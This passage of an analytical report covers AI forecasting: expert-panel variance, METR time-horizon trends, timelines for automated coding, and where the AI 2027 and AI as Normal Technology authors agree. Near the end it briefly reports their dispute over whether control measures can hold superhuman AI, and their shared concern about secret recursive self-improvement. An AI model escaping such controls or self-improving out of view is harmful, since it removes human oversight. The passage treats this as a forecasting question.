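The roughly even split between each expert's own uncertainty (49% of the total variation) and disagreement between experts (51%) is a split of variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. When every forecaster has equal weight,

total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

Suppose two experts forecast a benchmark score. Ana thinks it will be either 20 or 40, with equal probability, and Ben thinks the same of 40 and 60. Ana's mean is 30 and Ben's is 50. In each forecast, both possible scores are 10 points from the mean, so the variance is 100. The two means are also 10 points from the joint mean of 40, which adds another 100. Half of the total variance of 200 therefore comes from the experts' own uncertainty and half from their disagreement, much as on the panel.

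Now suppose Ana and Ben settle their disagreement and both expect a score of either 30 or 50. The variance falls from 200 to 100, but the standard deviation, which is in the same units as the score, falls only from about 14 points to 10. If the panel's experts also settled their disagreements but each stayed as unsure as before, the overall spread would shrink by about 30%, leaving most of the uncertainty for someone planning for AI.

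The split is an average over many questions, and its accuracy depends on how well the experts report their own uncertainty. If they are overconfident, as AI Digest's respondents were about revenue, their ranges are too narrow, and the true share of uncertainty within each expert is more than 49%.

### Vote shares reported as probabilities

One of the panel's most quoted results was wrong as first published. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and writes prize-worthy novels. The November 2025 report stated that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, and it used the 23% figure to contrast the panel with the leaders of AI companies.

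But the institute had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the progress that had occurred, not how probable each scenario was. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compared the difference to an election forecast, in which a candidate projected to get 55% of the vote may have an 80% or 90% chance of winning.

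Two panelists could both answer 23% and mean very different things. One is sure that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of the panel to see it as rapid, and so gives no chance to a panel majority for "rapid". The other thinks the answer will be obvious by 2030, with a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that no one will. The expected vote share is also the probability of rapid progress only in the second case.

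Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, at first defended presenting the figures as probabilities, arguing that the panel would later judge what had happened, which made it possible to reward good answers. The institute changed its mind after further argument from the blogger titotal. By 2 December it had corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

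Bouchard also objected that the "slow" scenario was already ambitious. In that scenario, the slowest one offered, AI can do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Murphy replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Murphy also mentioned that some people thought AI had already reached this level, which a reader found hard to believe. People who disagree this much about what AI can do today will probably disagree about 2030 even if they expect the same rate of progress.

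### What changed between summer 2025 and spring 2026

The panel's first repeated question was about AI's impact on society by 2040. Panelists spread their probability over the levels of Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the average levels that the same people expected in two surveys about nine months apart.

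| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. The public's forecasts hardly changed, so the gap between the public and the experts grew from 0.68 to 0.81, and the gap between the public and the superforecasters doubled.

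In the 2022 tournament, months of argument narrowed the gap on extinction only because the experts lowered their estimates. In the repeated panel, both groups raised their estimates, and the superforecasters, who had started lower, moved about twice as far. We would expect this if both groups saw the same evidence and it surprised the superforecasters more. There was plenty of surprising evidence. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert had forecast a score of 14% on a hard programming test for 2026, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

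Copying is another possible explanation. The institute publishes its results, so superforecasters could have seen in November that the experts expected more and adjusted their answers. Two rounds of this question are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a level. These rises and falls partly cancel out in the averages. Two groups' averages can also move closer together while the people within each group disagree as much as before.

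The public's forecasts stayed where they were during nine months of rapid AI progress and came no closer to those of the other two groups. It isn't clear why. Members of the public may follow AI less closely, or they may have seen the same news and thought it mattered less. They also spend the least time on each survey.

### When the panel expects AGI

The same spring survey asked about AGI, defined for the panel as a commercial system that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Panelists first gave the probability that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave a date, assuming this would happen. Because the first question asks for a probability, it avoids the confusion over vote shares.

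The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming AGI comes this century, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, and the experts gave a 75% chance that it would come by 2065. Without that assumption, the experts' chance is about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so it would reach 50% in about 2057.

In the 2022 tournament, experts predicted that "advanced AI" would arrive 14 years earlier than superforecasters predicted. On the panel, the superforecasters' date is three years earlier than the experts'. The panel used different people and definitions from the tournament, so this doesn't show that the tournament's superforecasters changed their minds, but superforecasters are no longer the more cautious group on this question.

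The panel's date is also hard to reconcile with the AI Impacts surveys. In December 2024, AI researchers gave an even chance by 2042 that machines could do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people. The panel's AGI has to do only non-physical work, can fail at a tenth of the tasks and can cost five times as much as people. It should therefore come first, but the panel puts it later, despite answering 16 months after the researchers. Part of the reason may be that AI Impacts asks what would be feasible, while the panel's question requires a product to be on sale and a majority of panelists to accept that it is AGI. But researchers asked about occupations rather than tasks gave 2098, so the panel is more cautious than the researchers asked about tasks and much less cautious than those asked about occupations.

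### Forecasts about open mathematical problems

Mathematics is one of the few areas where these surveys can be tested against a major result. In 2023 AI Impacts asked when AI would be able to solve long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute listed seven of these prize problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. Researchers gave AI an even chance of reaching this milestone within 27 years, or by around 2050. In the December 2024 survey, the date was about 2054. This forecast moved slightly later, while the forecast for machines doing every task moved five years earlier. Some of the shift may be noise, because only about 250 people answered for each task in 2023.

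OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came in September 2026, about 28 years before the later of those two dates. AI Impacts counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in less than a year, so the milestone may have been feasible before OpenAI published anything, perhaps as early as autumn 2025.

The panel had been closer. In 2025 its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and the most pessimistic quarter gave less than 30%. Now that AI has done so, the median forecast has a Brier score of 0.16, compared with less than 0.04 for anyone in the optimistic quarter and more than 0.49 for anyone in the pessimistic quarter. The optimists had considered this result at least 2.7 times as likely as the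 pessimists had, so an observer who started with even odds between the two camps should now be at least 73% confident in the optimists' view of AI and mathematics.

However, forecasters get no extra credit on a question with a 2040 deadline for expecting the result in 2026. AIgazine, a news site, reports that the experts gave a 20% chance of success by 2030. If that chance is spread evenly over the period, the chance of success by September 2026 is only about 5%.

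Past experience would have been a poor guide, since one solution in 25 years suggests only about a 45% chance that anyone, with or without AI, would solve another problem by 2040. The median expert's forecast was 60%, which implies some speedup from AI. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems besides Navier–Stokes. Few people had predicted such progress. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, did so in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

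The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 solved a second Millennium problem. Levent Alpöge guided Anthropic's Claude through part of the work. Claude's contribution easily counts as substantial assistance, so the proof would have satisfied the panel's condition even without the Navier–Stokes result. Under a strict reading, it might not satisfy the AI Impacts question, which asked what AI itself could do, because a mathematician helped to steer the proof.

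The rule for confirming a solution can also delay the answer to a forecasting question by years. The Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, so a question that depended on the award would stay open until late 2028 at the earliest, even though computers have already checked both proofs.

In 2023 AI Impacts also asked researchers to name an occupation that would be among the last that machines could fully automate. More named a job in computing or mathematics than in any other field.

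## One agreed trend, several forecasts: the time-horizon data and AI 2027

Computing is also the field where forecasters can measure AI's progress best. Many forecasts of when AI will automate coding start from METR's time horizons, and few forecasters dispute that these horizons have grown exponentially. The forecasts still differ by years, and the AI Futures Project has moved its own dates both later and earlier while relying on the same trend.

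### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which uses 170 tasks. Picking out which of four files is a script takes three seconds, and writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour. The longest tasks take up to 30 hours. Skilled professionals made timed attempts at most of the tasks, and METR used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For 21 tasks, it had only researchers' estimates.

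Each AI attempts each task about eight times. AIs usually succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a falling curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and METR chooses h and β to fit each AI's record. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an 80% chance, (t / h)^β must equal 1/4, so an AI with β = 1 has an 80% horizon a quarter as long as its 50% horizon.

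For the AIs that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, so it lagged by at least two doublings. Toby Ord calculates in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that, at seven months per doubling, tasks that today's best AI completes half the time should be within the 80% horizon of the best AI about 14 months later.

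An AI with a 50% horizon of two hours can have a much higher or lower chance of success on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### A faster trend since 2024

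In the first results, the 50% horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (2025). A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gave the seven-month doubling time. But o3 was above the line, and Kwa and colleagues suggested that the trend might have sped up in 2024.

METR (2026) revised the test in January 2026. The new version has 228 tasks, including 31 (up from 14) that take a person eight hours or more. The table gives the doubling time on the old and new versions, using METR's old estimates for AIs from before 2023.

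| AIs released | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Progress has been faster since 2024 on both the old and new task sets. The new tasks make recent progress look faster still, although the AIs themselves did not change. METR's time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR considers the new set better but acknowledges that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks.

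A tenfold increase in task length doesn't always add the same difficulty for AIs either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AIs than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading AIs crossed the easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, which may explain some of the apparent speedup. It can't explain all of it, because the longest horizon then rose from 60 minutes to 320 by November 2025, doubling about every four months.

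### Trouble beyond 16 hours

In February 2026 METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. To find where an AI starts to fail, METR needs tasks the AI can't do, and few of those were left. Humans had been timed on only five of the 31 longest tasks, and the lengths of the rest were estimates. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*).

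In March METR (2026) tested how much reasonable changes to the analysis would change the results. Leaving out tasks that anyone can look up online cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to about seven. Surprisingly, the 50% horizon also fell, to nine hours, when METR improved Opus 4.6's record by assuming it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Removing those failures made the fitted curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon but nearly doubled the 80% one. When METR added the Mythos preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

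The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A consistent error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months of growth if the horizon doubles every four months. One untested problem could affect the growth rate itself. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, their times would understate how much harder those tasks are.

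### Dates four years apart from the same measurement

METR's 80% horizon for the Mythos preview in May 2026 was 3.1 hours. Suppose that an AI could replace a company's programmers once its 80% horizon reached one work-year, or 2,000 hours. The number of doublings needed is

log₂(2,000 / 3.1) ≈ 9.3

Three work-years would need 10.9. The table gives the time from May 2026 under three assumptions about growth.

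| Each doubling takes | One work-year | Three work-years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 65 months (October 2031) | 76 months (September 2032) |
| 4 months | 37 months (June 2029) | 44 months (January 2030) |
| 4 months at first, then 10% less each time | 25 months (June 2028) | 27 months (August 2028) |

A forecaster can defend any of these. A doubling time of seven months matches the trend since 2019, four months is close to the trend since 2023, and the last row assumes that the speedup will continue. Forecasters have to use their judgment to choose the required horizon, because nobody has seen an AI replace a company's programmers. One work-year is also about 67 times as long as the longest task in METR's test.

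The speed of doubling matters more than the required horizon in this example. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four brings the one-year date forward by 28 months, while tripling the required horizon delays it by 11 months at most. In the last row, tripling it adds only two months, because each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before: 4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24 and so on. However many doublings there are, they take less than 40 months in total, so on this assumption the horizon would be infinite by September 2029.

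### The dispute over faster-than-exponential growth

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, relied partly on a curve of this kind. Defenders of the curve argue that an AI able to do everything a person can would have no limit on the length of its tasks, and that steady exponential growth never reaches that point. Later doublings could also be easier than earlier ones, because someone who can run a one-year project may need few new skills to run a two-year one.

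In June 2025, titotal criticized the calculations behind the scenario, and this curve in particular, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. In titotal's view, a model needs a strong conceptual justification or a successful check against existing data before anyone acts on its predictions, and the curve had neither.

The last row of the table shows why the curve worried critics. If the true horizon in May 2026 had been 3.1 minutes instead of 3.1 hours, AI would need almost six more doublings to reach one work-year. At a steady four months each, those doublings would add about two years. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, they add only seven months. The forecast therefore depends much more on the assumption that doubling times shrink than on the measured horizon.

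Eli Lifland checked titotal's article for errors before it came out and agreed with some of the criticisms. The group also released an updated model that June, though titotal thought most of the objections still applied to it. Lifland replied that the model was still the "least bad" one available, and that publishing it let other people see the reasoning and find the faults. (Members of the group later wrote a joint statement with other critics.)

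Lifland didn't fully rely on the model, even though it was the best available. Its median date for a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly more demanding than Automated Coder, was December 2028. His own median was 2030, because he suspected the model had faults he hadn't found.

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* took METR's first results as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts, while many other readers took them to mean that AGI would arrive within five years. In August 2025, METR put GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes. In the discussion on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), one reader pointed out that the faster-than-exponential line in *AI 2027* reached four hours by the end of that year. The Mythos preview hadn't reached four hours even in May 2026. The scenario's curve was therefore too fast, though a curve that bends upwards more slowly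 could still be right.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the idea more formally on four measures of progress, including METR's 50% horizon. It fitted eight curves to the early part of each record and checked how well each predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures. The best overall fit was a pair of straight lines, one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, and one for other models. The reasoning models had made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

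Because Epoch AI used the logarithm of the horizon, a straight line means a constant doubling time. Its best fit supports a single change to a faster exponential (the middle row of the table) more than it supports growth that keeps getting faster. But several curves that keep bending upwards fit the data nearly as well, and Epoch AI couldn't determine the exact rate. Progress had not sped up on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which an AI gets five attempts and no outside tools.

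The faster trend might also end. Much of the speedup probably came from AI companies expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems that a computer can check. Companies can't keep multiplying the computing power they use for this once it takes up a large part of their budgets. If the 80% horizon doubled every four months until the start of 2027 and every seven months after that, it would reach one work-year in about April 2031.

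### Three forecasts of Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project replaced its model in December 2025 and began forecasting Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coders. The table gives Lifland's and Daniel Kokotajlo's median dates and what changed from the previous forecast.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | What changed |
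|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 | Model |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Data and judgment |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Mainly model |

Lifland's date for a superhuman coder had been 2030, so his new date was about two years later even though the new milestone was slightly easier. The trend in METR's data had not slowed. Most of the delay came from the new model's assumption that AI would speed up research less before it had fully automated coding.

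In April 2026 the AI Futures Project gave four reasons for its earlier dates:

1. It switched to METR's revised test.
2. It added results for new AIs, including Opus 4.6.
3. Both forecasters shortened their estimates of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.
4. After seeing Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one.

The first reason is partly a change in the measuring instrument, while the second is new data about AI. The third overlaps with both because it is a judgment about them. The fourth is Kokotajlo's judgment alone, since METR's results can't show what horizon a company would need.

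The simple extrapolation gives a rough idea of how much the last two mattered. Starting from a horizon of 3.1 hours, it reaches three work-years in 60 months if the doubling time is 5.5 months, and in 44 months if it is four. Reducing the requirement to one work-year saves another seven months. The change in doubling time therefore probably mattered more than twice as much as the change in the requirement, although the full model is more complicated and Kokotajlo's median moved by only about a year and a half.

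Lifland and Kokotajlo also cited the rapid growth in sales of Anthropic's coding agent. Some company researchers expected automated AI research even sooner than the group did, but the group gave their view little weight because many other researchers expected it later.

By August, Lifland and colleagues were less willing to rely on time horizons. They weren't sure what horizon Automated Coder would require, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They therefore added two other ways to estimate the date. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they preferred, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

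In a simplified version, uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that the doubling time was five months, and that Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the milestone in May 2028. In the full model the growth rate rises over time, which helps explain why Kokotajlo's final date was earlier.

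This method makes the endpoint less uncertain, but the starting point is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, probably an underestimate because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff found an average of 4. If Kokotajlo's other two estimates are unchanged, the forecast for Automated Coder is May 2029 with an uplift of 1.2 and September 2027 with an uplift of 4.

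Lifland and colleagues found it somewhat encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. But each forecaster set the parameters for all three methods, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if different people had set them for each method. The group admits that they may have leaned towards values that confirmed their existing views, although they tried to choose the values before looking at the results.

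The group also changed the question slightly for its August forecasts. It had never settled whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and members had assumed different things. Now it specified that the dates assumed progress as fast as is technically feasible, which would make them earlier for anyone who had been allowing for a slowdown.

The forecasters shared a model but still disagreed. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of Automated Coder by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's corresponding dates were June 2027 and October 2070. Lifland allows extra time for unknown faults in the model, as he did in 2025, and for shortages of training data. Kokotajlo thinks the model leaves out little of importance. He was also reassured that progress had been about 75% as fast as in *AI 2027*. That pace alone would put the milestone in mid-2027. The group revised its forecasts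 again in November, after new evidence about how much AI was speeding up research.

### Whether coding tests represent real work

These forecasts also assume that success on METR's tasks carries over to the work of an AI company. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are unrealistic and METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. A computer scores every task, none involves working with anyone else, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences.

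METR has acknowledged most of the problems with the tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for "messiness", which included whether a task was novel or its environment changed. AIs did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate to the less messy ones. Kwa and colleagues also found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's own software to fix the same problems. AI performance was in line with the contractors' times. A time horizon could therefore be several times shorter if it were based on the times of people who already know the project.

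If the measured time horizon is wrong but its growth rate is right, a forecaster can correct for the error by requiring a longer horizon. Kokotajlo and Lifland require horizons of a year or more, which may already include such a correction. A tenfold error adds 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months if each doubling takes four months. The problem would be more serious if AI performance on real work were improving more slowly than the test scores.

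In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the companies' own data to estimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete with 80% success. He finds that these tasks take a person at most about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons projected from benchmark scores were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He also found that OpenAI's horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

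How fast the time horizon grows depends on which success rate one follows. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour research tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour ones. If we treat these as three-hour and six-hour tasks and fit METR's type of curve, the 50% horizon rises from about 54 minutes to 2 hours and 20 minutes, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 17 minutes.

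Both results are rough because they come from the same four percentages, and researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to AI. But the results suggest that agents became much better at long tasks while still failing many short ones. A company that can check an agent's work cheaply may care more about the 50% horizon. But doing without programmers requires reliability, so Naam's figures are a good reason to expect Automated Coder later than the benchmark trend implies.

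AI agents' success also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Epoch AI warns that its evidence of acceleration comes mostly from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train AI directly on the problems.

In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some require judgment about research. In one, AIs had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This result matters less for Automated Coder, which requires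 only coding, than for a superhuman AI researcher, which would also have to decide what was worth testing.

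## What the authors of AI 2027 and of AI as Normal Technology agree on

Two forecasters could agree on when AI will automate coding and still disagree about what happens next. The best-known dispute of this kind is between the group behind *AI 2027* and two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who published *AI as Normal Technology* twelve days after *AI 2027*. In November 2025, members of both sides wrote a joint article, which showed that they expected much the same things to happen before 2029.

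### Two views of what capable AI would do

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that superhuman AI would change the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. The forecast is a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, written after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the story, AI agents are clumsy in 2025 but improve until they can do AI research themselves. Progress then speeds up sharply and leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for this, though their median dates were later.

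Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect its large effects to take decades. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes four stages: inventing AI methods, building useful products, people deciding to adopt them, and those products spreading through the economy. Different things limit the speed of each stage, and a better model directly affects only the first. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks of not replacing it.

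*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes capability from power, which is the ability to change one's environment. In the passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, the paper uses this distinction to answer the idea that superintelligent AI would make human labour superfluous. It argues that people can limit what a capable system is allowed to do, and that a growing share of human work would consist of controlling AI. It adds that better tools, including AI, make people more capable.

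Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that disappointment with GPT-5 was no reason to adopt their view, and that a breakthrough the next day would be no reason to drop it. This is consistent, but it rules out most of the evidence that other forecasters use. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like is one suggestive example in their favor. It was strikingly accurate about the technology, but he has conceded that its predictions about social effects mostly pointed the wrong way.

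### A failed search for disagreement

In July 2025 Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027* and Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, attended a workshop at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They spent two days looking for a near-term question on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. Christiano and Yudkowsky had the same problem in 2021 and eventually bet on a side issue. Carlini instead drafted an article about what the group agreed on, which the others rewrote until it represented their views. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published it on *Asterisk* magazine's blog as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

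Much of the article is about "strong AGI", which the authors describe as "humans in the cloud". Such a system would learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and could do virtually everything they do, but faster and more cheaply. The table lists the five points of agreement that are forecasts.

| Both sides agree | What they still dispute |
|---|---|
| Until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology. People will move to new tasks as AI takes over old ones, and research will speed up, but not dramatically. | The *AI 2027* authors think this may stop being true somewhat before strong AGI. |
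| Strong AGI developed and deployed within ten years would not be a normal technology. | The *AI 2027* authors think it will more likely than not arrive in that time. Narayanan and Kapoor think building it requires long feedback from the real world. |
| AI could saturate most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. | How much this would show about real work |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and even at the end of that year AI may fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight. | The *AI 2027* authors expect these failures to end within about ten years, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to last much longer. |
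| AI will matter at least as much as the internet. | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |

*AI 2027* only barely agreed with the fourth point. At the time, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035.

The other six points are about policy. Both sides consider alignment unsolved and think today's AI should not control critical systems, such as nuclear weapons. They want outside audits of AI developers, more technical expertise in government, and wider use of AI in the economy. They also agree that rapid AI self-improvement inside a company would be dangerous if it happened in secret. But Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control very capable AI without solving alignment, while the *AI 2027* authors expect other controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

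One forecast that both sides shared already looks wrong for mathematics. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came ten months after the article.

### What would count against each side

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have been wrong if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate the research that produces their successors. They think mixing the two positions tends to be inconsistent, so if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about nearly everything.

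Narayanan and Kapoor also make two narrower predictions. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that there is no reason evolution would have given humans the best possible Brier scores, a measure of forecasting accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that their argument wasn't about biology. They think raw computation helps much less in forecasting than in chess, so people with good data and tools can already get close to the limit of possible accuracy. The near-tie between bots and professionals on Metaculus in summer 2026 is consistent with that. If the bots pull well ahead, the forecasting prediction will be wrong.

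The joint article doesn't name an event that would refute *AI 2027*. Time passing without strong AGI would count against it, but only slowly, for the same reason that an AI failing to win Olympiad gold would have supported Christiano's view only a little. When a reader asked what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind, the authors said they were still working on measures that could tell the two futures apart.

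One difficulty is that the two sides disagree about what the cruxes are. Alexander considered recursive self-improvement central and was surprised that *AI as Normal Technology* hardly mentioned it. Narayanan and Kapoor had left it out because they thought better technical design couldn't remove obstacles outside the AI system. They found written rebuttals mostly unhelpful and preferred moderated conversations, much as some participants in the 2022 tournament had wanted calls instead of comments.

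### What a benchmark could settle

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* both expect AI to saturate existing benchmarks. Another high score is therefore about equally likely on either view, and does little to settle their disagreement about when AI will reach certain capabilities. *AI 2027* treats RE-Bench and HCAST, a set of METR's software tasks, as important evidence about the automation of AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, think such tests measure the wrong thing, and expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. A test of open-ended research would be more useful, since the two sides should expect different results.

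The two sides define "AGI" differently, and no test can settle what it means. *AI 2027* uses the term for what a system can do. For Narayanan and Kapoor, AGI depends on both a system and its environment, so a laboratory can't produce it alone, and people may not be able to tell even afterwards whether someone has built it. The two sides could therefore see the same system pass the same tests and disagree about whether strong AGI had arrived.

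People disagree even about how fast AI is being adopted now, although usage data can help measure it. Enthusiasts point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that it took roughly another year to reach 200 million, and that trying a product is different from changing how one works. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on a given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures are now old, but they show why counting users doesn't resolve the argument.

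The last part of the dispute concerns limits set by the physical and social world, such as the need for real experiments, scarce computing power, and regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor apply Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI makes a share p of research work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

The table assumes that AI does its share of the work 100 times as fast.

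| Share of research that AI speeds up | Overall speedup |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 4.8 times |
| 95% | 17 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

This helps explain how the two sides can expect similar things in the next few years and very different things later. While people still do a fifth of the work, even extremely fast AI leaves research less than five times as fast. The *AI 2027* authors expect that remaining share to disappear, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect stubborn bottlenecks, including some that nobody has noticed yet. A benchmark can measure how fast AI does the tasks in it, but can't show how much necessary work it leaves out. (The formula also treats the mix of work as fixed, whereas researchers would probably find ways to do less of whatever was slow.)

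### Whether economists disagree about AI or its effects

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who make very different economic forecasts disagree "about the AI, not about the economics". Karger, Kuusela and colleagues tested this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, and reached the opposite conclusion. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026.

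Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the economy overall and in each scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. Their median forecast for annual US growth in the five years to 2030 was 2.5%, or 3.3% if progress was rapid. Even the AI experts expected annual growth of only 5.3% by 2050 in the rapid scenario.

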